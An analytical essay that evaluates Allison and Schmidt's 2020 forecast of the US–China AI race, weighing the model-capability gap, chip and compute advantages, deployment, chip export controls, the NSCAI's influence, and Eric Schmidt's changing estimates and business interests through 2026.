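In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Epoch AI's Barry found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had half a year earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also put the overall lead at about six months, at a Harvard forum that Allison moderated in October. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that the other speaker, Ylli Bajraktari, called the race increasingly "neck and neck". The writer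 Dan Wang estimated the lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, which Freedom Frequency published in November.

Breakthroughs have protected the American lead less than Allison and Schmidt expected. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. According to Bogaart and colleagues, progress on Epoch AI's general index has been faster since companies added this feature. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, only 130 days after OpenAI's. Chinese companies can now implement a new technique so quickly that its inventor gets only a few months' advantage.

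For frontier models, the forecast was right that the United States would have only a narrow lead, but has so far been wrong that China would "quickly" pass it. The forecast's five years ended in August 2025 at the latest, and China had not passed the United States by December 2026. China could still do so within the decade, as the looser forecast predicted. Graylin estimates the gap at two to three months, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14.

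### Brain power and computing power

"In AI, brain power matters more than computing power," Allison and Schmidt wrote in the Belfer Center paper. They correctly expected America's lead in advanced semiconductors to last but gave it little weight. That lead now looks like America's largest advantage.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and from that how many chips it could hold. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least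 2028.

According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China.

Sullivan's figures in The Harvard Crimson are harder to interpret. He said that China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) also expect Huawei to produce about 4 percent of Nvidia's total, but they measure computing power rather than the number of chips. The 40 percent figure is well above Epoch AI's split, which gives China about 14 percent of the American amount. Remote access may explain part of the difference, since Epoch AI counts chips by where they end up and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries.

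Sullivan credits the American lead largely to chips. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a compute advantage of about nine to one matters more than a few months' lead in research, because more compute can run more AI researchers and workers. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that many Chinese researchers move to America partly because they can use far more compute there.

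Still, Chinese companies aren't years behind despite having so little compute, which suggests that compute doesn't decide everything. Their researchers have got a great deal out of scarce chips. They may also have saved effort through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bajraktari counts this among China's usual methods, while Graylin thinks it explains much less of China's progress than critics claim. Allison and Schmidt were right to take Chinese talent seriously, but they were too confident in ranking it above compute.

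### Who uses AI more

Graylin argues that China is ahead in deployment. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, has more than 100 million daily users. Developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times and made more than 180,000 variants of them. China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

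These numbers show that Chinese AI is popular, but not that China's economy uses AI more than America's does. A download may not lead to lasting use. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI, and OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from the large American companies.

In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist who has written a book on Chinese financial technology, discusses why China may be less far ahead in adoption than many people assume. He distinguishes the races for frontier capabilities, for use at home and for use abroad. The evidence for China is strongest in the race for use abroad, where its companies offer capable models at low prices and let anyone download them.

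American companies also use Chinese models. Ding notes in ChinAI that Perplexity, an AI search company, lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Graylin, the coding company Cursor trained the same model further and presented the result as its own. Such cases extend China's influence over the technology, but they also increase the use of AI in the American economy.

Open-weight models also break the loop that Allison and Schmidt described. A company that runs one on its own machines need not send any data to China, and Graylin points out that the Chinese developers cannot track its use in detail. Wide use abroad can therefore bring a Chinese company reputation and customers without the data that were supposed to keep it ahead.

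Allison and Schmidt's "full-spectrum" claim includes military use, which is harder to judge. Graylin cites reports that American forces planned operations in Iran with a 20-month-old model, because security approval for newer ones can take more than a year. He thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. Ding believes the American military probably leads the world in using commercial cloud services, and that China uses technology and staff shared between the military and industry less efficiently. Approval times and cloud use are indirect measures of how well a military uses AI.

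The forecast about deployment was partly right. China leads in installing robots and in spreading downloadable models, and it already led in mobile payments in 2019. There is no good evidence that Chinese businesses in general use AI more than American ones, and the cloud figures suggest the opposite. Where China has pulled ahead since 2020, low prices, manufacturing and the decision to release model weights explain more of its success than the amount of data its population produces.

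## The strategy they proposed and its place in US policy

Allison and Schmidt thought the United States could still win, and they ended the Belfer Center paper with "five pointers toward a winning strategy". They offered this advice to the NSCAI, which Schmidt chaired.

### The five pointers

1. Americans must recognize that they have a serious rival. Allison and Schmidt welcome the competition, since marathon runners go faster in company than alone.
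2. The United States can't be the biggest, but it can be the smartest, by recruiting the best people from all 7.7 billion on Earth. China, they write, gave citizenship to only 1,000 foreign-born people in the previous year.
3. English is the common language of science, business and the web, so Chinese people must either speak it or talk to themselves.
4. American companies built the main platforms first, from Android to Instagram. If they keep improving them, the rest of the world may have to go on using them.
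5. The two countries must cooperate wherever neither can protect its vital interests alone. The examples are climate change, financial crises, and preventing North Korea or Taiwan from dragging them into a war. Allison and Schmidt "suspect" that limiting AI might belong on the list.

Allison and Schmidt's proposal is more a list of American strengths than a strategy. Only the advice on talent clearly calls for new laws, and they leave the need for immigration reform to a footnote. They don't specify a budget, visa rule or deadline.

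Allison and Schmidt also exaggerate some of America's strengths. They write that more than half the world's people speak English, but common estimates are around 1.5 billion, or about a fifth. They count the chip designer Arm among America's platforms, although it is a British company that Japan's SoftBank owned at the time.

English did help in a way Allison and Schmidt hadn't mentioned. At a 2023 Harvard talk with Allison, Schmidt said that Chinese companies needed more Chinese-language data to train their models (Cunningham, 2023, *Eric Schmidt on Benefits, Challenges of AI*). But Chinese companies can also train on English text, so the advantage is limited. Schmidt also cited TikTok that evening as a Chinese success, and TikTok had won huge numbers of users from the American platforms that were supposed to hold them.

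### Five unanswered questions

Allison and Schmidt also list five questions about an unconstrained race that leave them "uneasy". One is whether machines a thousand times smarter than humans could cause one of the disasters of science fiction. They are skeptical, but they admit that the line between science fiction and fact has been eroding faster than they imagined. Another is whether small deviations in an AI system's behavior could grow into catastrophic ones, a worry they take from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and call "Kissinger's Specter".

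The rest come from the Cold War. In 1945 President Truman asked his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, to consider sharing the American atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union. Nothing came of it, but Allison and Schmidt wonder whether the United States and China should explore developing military AI together. They also ask whether the two countries have shared interests they haven't yet noticed. Washington and Moscow discovered theirs through close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and responded with a hotline, arms control treaties and joint efforts to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

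Finally, Allison and Schmidt ask whether an AI race would ever level off, as the nuclear one did, and write that they "have not been able to identify any analogous plateau". The nuclear race reached its plateau once each superpower could survive a first strike and still destroy the attacker, so that neither could win a nuclear war. Allison and Schmidt credit this stalemate, mutual assured destruction (MAD), with contributing to seven decades without a war between great powers.

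They don't explain why, but one fairly clear reason is that a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads, while a better AI model is useful in business, science and war, however good the last one was.

In March 2025, Schmidt proposed a substitute strategy with Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They warned that treating AI as a new Manhattan Project, the crash program that built the atomic bomb, could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). They expected rivals to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to a decisive lead, and called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

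According to Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, Schmidt told a Washington conference that June how this might happen. In his scenario, a country about six months behind realizes it will never catch up once the leader's progress accelerates, and it then has to consider bombing the leader's data centers.

The strategy is a poor replacement for mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, striking first is suicidal, whereas in Schmidt's scenario the weaker country has a reason to strike first, and soon. The threat also works only if each side can see how far the other has progressed.

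### Winning and holding back

Allison and Schmidt know that calling for both victory and restraint sounds contradictory. They answer that companies routinely compete and cooperate at the same time. Apple and Samsung are ruthless rivals in smartphones, yet Samsung is Apple's largest supplier of components.

The two aims are consistent in principle, because a country can try to build the best AI and still agree not to let it launch weapons. But the Apple–Samsung relationship works because courts will enforce the companies' contracts and Apple can inspect every part it buys. The comparison leaves this out, and the United States and China have no court above them and can't easily inspect each other's models.

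Allison and Schmidt also believe the United States and China can coexist "if their only alternative is mutual destruction". That threat is a good reason to cooperate on nuclear weapons, and perhaps on the climate. But they see no equivalent of mutual assured destruction in AI, and offer only the hope that something similar applies.

Schmidt's later remarks make restraint look even harder. "Even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified," he said at Harvard in November 2024, according to The Harvard Crimson. If that is true, a country that slows down risks falling behind for good. In May 2026 Schmidt himself raised the problem of cheating, saying that after an agreement one side might develop something better and break its word to get ahead. He compared this to the oil cartel OPEC, according to CEOInterviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), a transcript of the talk. Any serious agreement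 would need a way to catch cheating, and the five pointers don't include one.

Both men have endorsed narrower limits. At the 2024 event they wanted humans to keep control of weapons use and of AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024). Two days earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Schmidt had sounded different in 2023, when he said of warfare that "we don't have time for a human in the loop", though he may have been predicting this rather than recommending it.

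Both have also worked on cooperation. Allison wrote an article with Kissinger on AI arms control in 2023. Fan (2025) reports in *Cooperation on AI hailed at WAIC* that Schmidt discussed competition and cooperation at the opening of Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025.

### The paper and the commission

In the NSCAI's final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that China could surpass the United States in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". Allison and colleagues quote this passage in *The Great Tech Rivalry*. The forecast in the Belfer Center paper is almost exactly the same, but Schmidt worked on both texts, so the agreement isn't evidence that either influenced the other.

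Allison and Schmidt's advice is closest to the commission's on immigration. The commission wanted to give green cards to foreign students who earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at accredited American universities, which would have been a concrete way to recruit the world's best people.

The commission was far more specific about money. It called for more federal research funding and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

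The two texts barely overlap on chips. The commission recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, but Allison and Schmidt don't propose any such controls in the paper.

Allison and Schmidt may also have taken ideas from the commission, since they quote its interim report to support their advice on competition and talent.

### What became law or rule

Allison and Schmidt placed the most weight on their immigration advice, but it has had the least effect. Congress did not adopt the green card proposal. The House passed a version in 2022, but negotiators left it out of the final law, the CHIPS and Science Act. Allison called for a "Million Talents Program" in *The Hill* in September 2021, and he and Schmidt argued for it together in *Foreign Policy* the following year.

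The CHIPS and Science Act provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry. The commission had supported such subsidies, but a chip shortage during the pandemic and worries about depending on Taiwan gave Congress strong reasons of its own. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is a little more than double, well short of the proposed fivefold increase.

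The evidence of influence is strongest for chip restrictions. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the policy to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had worked at the NSCAI. Schmidt said in the May 2026 talk that, while on the commission, he worked with both the Trump and Biden administrations to get chip restrictions introduced.

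People from the commission probably helped bring about the controls, but that doesn't mean Allison and Schmidt's paper did, since it never recommended them.

The US rules on selling chips to China have changed repeatedly since 2022. China AI Dispatch reports in *The Boarding* that Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed sales of the H200 in January 2026 on condition that the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Chinese cloud companies rejected those terms.

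According to Counterpoint Research, about ten Chinese companies received licenses to buy up to 75,000 H200s each after President Trump met Xi in May. If the companies bought all of them, they would have about 750,000 chips, roughly nine times the estimated capacity of Huawei's large data center at Horinger.

The latest rule is stricter. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese companies had been using overseas data centers to run chips they couldn't import. A House committee has also advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Fudan University. The bill is close to what the NSCAI recommended in 2021.

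Other parts of Trump's policy resemble Allison and Schmidt's advice to build on American platforms. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning would mean a world that "runs on the American technology stack". This is an argument for selling American chips widely, and Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on them than for China to build its own. Nothing suggests that he got the idea from Allison and Schmidt.

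### Who gained from the warning

Journalists questioned Schmidt's motives almost at once. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's “high-tech authoritarianism”*, pointed out that he had invested in AI start-ups and had a huge holding in Google's parent, Alphabet. Vanian wrote that Schmidt and some politicians appeared to be stoking fears of China to create urgency about AI funding. Schmidt argued that basic research needed public money because it cost more than any philanthropist or company could provide.

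Schmidt also had a more specific conflict of interest. He and Allison list antitrust action against America's "national champions" among the country's handicaps, and Google's Android and YouTube among its strengths. Two months after the paper was published, the Justice Department sued Google, alleging that it was an illegal monopoly. Allison and Schmidt disclose Kai-Fu Lee's investments in the paper, but not Schmidt's.

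CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had continued to invest in AI companies while he chaired the commission. His spokesperson said he had followed all the rules. Even if he had, whether someone who stood to profit from government spending on AI should have led the body that recommended it is still open to question.

Schmidt still has interests in the subject. In 2021 he and Ylli Bajraktari founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a successor to the commission. Schmidt chairs it and is its main funder. At SCSP's annual AI+ Expo, companies such as OpenAI and Lockheed Martin show their products to officials, and Goldman describes "soft lobbying" throughout the event. At the 2025 Expo, Schmidt said he wanted some government money to go to companies building defensive drone swarms. A year later, while urging the military to invest more in drones, he mentioned that he had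 a company in Ukraine and had built several data center businesses.

Bajraktari's connection to Schmidt also affects how much his view of the race adds, because he spoke at Allison's forum in October 2026 as the head of an organization that Schmidt funds.

Transformer argues that the whole industry has used the threat from China to get what it wants. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", meaning a crash program to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer also has a stake in the debate, because it discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, which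 funded two research groups that Transformer names among the influences on Biden's China policy.

Transformer also disputes the premise. China's "AI+" plan aims to spread AI through industry and never mentions AGI. This is a serious objection to Schmidt's 2024 argument that the first country to build AGI would gain a "very, very profound advantage". It is a much weaker objection to the 2020 paper, in which Allison and Schmidt argued that China's strength was in applying AI.

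Schmidt's interests are a good reason to check his figures, but they don't make the warning wrong. People with no stake in his companies also see a fairly close contest. In congressional testimony in April 2026, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind.

### Changing estimates

Allison and his co-authors repeated the peer-competitor claim in *The Great Tech Rivalry* in December 2021. Schmidt was one of the paper's outside reviewers and is listed first among its key sources on AI, so its view was not independent of his. He and Allison also published an article on the technology race in *The Wall Street Journal* that year.

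Allison and colleagues corrected the confusion over which Go champion had lost in 2017. Some of their new figures were better for the United States. China now had seven of the world's twenty most valuable internet companies instead of nine, and three of the top ten AI start-ups instead of five, but their conclusion stayed the same. They made one useful change, adding hardware to the breakthroughs that would favor the United States.

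By the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT had shifted attention to large language models, Schmidt put China "a couple of years" behind. He attributed the gap to a late start, a lack of advanced chips and the shortage of Chinese data. At the same event, Allison recalled that he and Schmidt had urged policymakers three or four years earlier to treat China as a "full-spectrum competitor". That label is of little use in judging who is winning if it can describe a country that is an equal in applying AI but two years behind in frontier models.

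In November 2024, Schmidt changed his mind about how far China trailed the United States in AI. The Harvard Crimson reported him as saying that the United States was falling behind, and that limits on chips had "worked for a while". Russia Matters' account of the same event is milder and describes the two countries as "close". The milder version fits better with his Bloomberg interview about his new book. In an excerpt published by CEOInterviews as *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he says he had thought China was two to two and a half years behind, but new Chinese models had proved him wrong and had either caught up or were "very close behind".

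A year later, Schmidt was more confident about America. At another Harvard forum, he said China might fall behind because its companies lacked capital (Chang, *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*). In 2024, he had credited China's progress partly to heavy state subsidies. In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (2025), an essay for TIME, he argued that America could stay ahead in 2026 only if it competed on all fronts.

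In May 2026 Schmidt estimated the gap between American and Chinese AI at about six months. He said that Chinese companies were getting close to the best American models with weaker Huawei chips and clever software, and that the chip restrictions had become less effective. He also said that a year earlier he had put the gap at one to two years. That is hard to reconcile with his remarks of November 2024, or with his June 2025 talk, in which he described a rival six months behind.

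Schmidt has sometimes told audiences that China was well behind, which counts against the idea that he simply exaggerates the threat. But because his estimates have swung, any single one is weak evidence. His latest figure is more credible because it agrees with independent measures of the gap. President Trump sounded much less worried in a clip that opens Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), saying, "We are leading China by a lot."

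Schmidt repeated the six-month estimate in San Francisco on October 22, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He reportedly added that China had an advantage in model cost and deployment speed, and that most countries would end up using Chinese AI. He also said that China was not America's enemy and that the competition was not zero-sum. China Daily is state-owned and has an obvious reason to select such remarks. But if most countries do end up using Chinese AI, American companies will lose the worldwide hold on platforms that he and Allison counted on in 2020.
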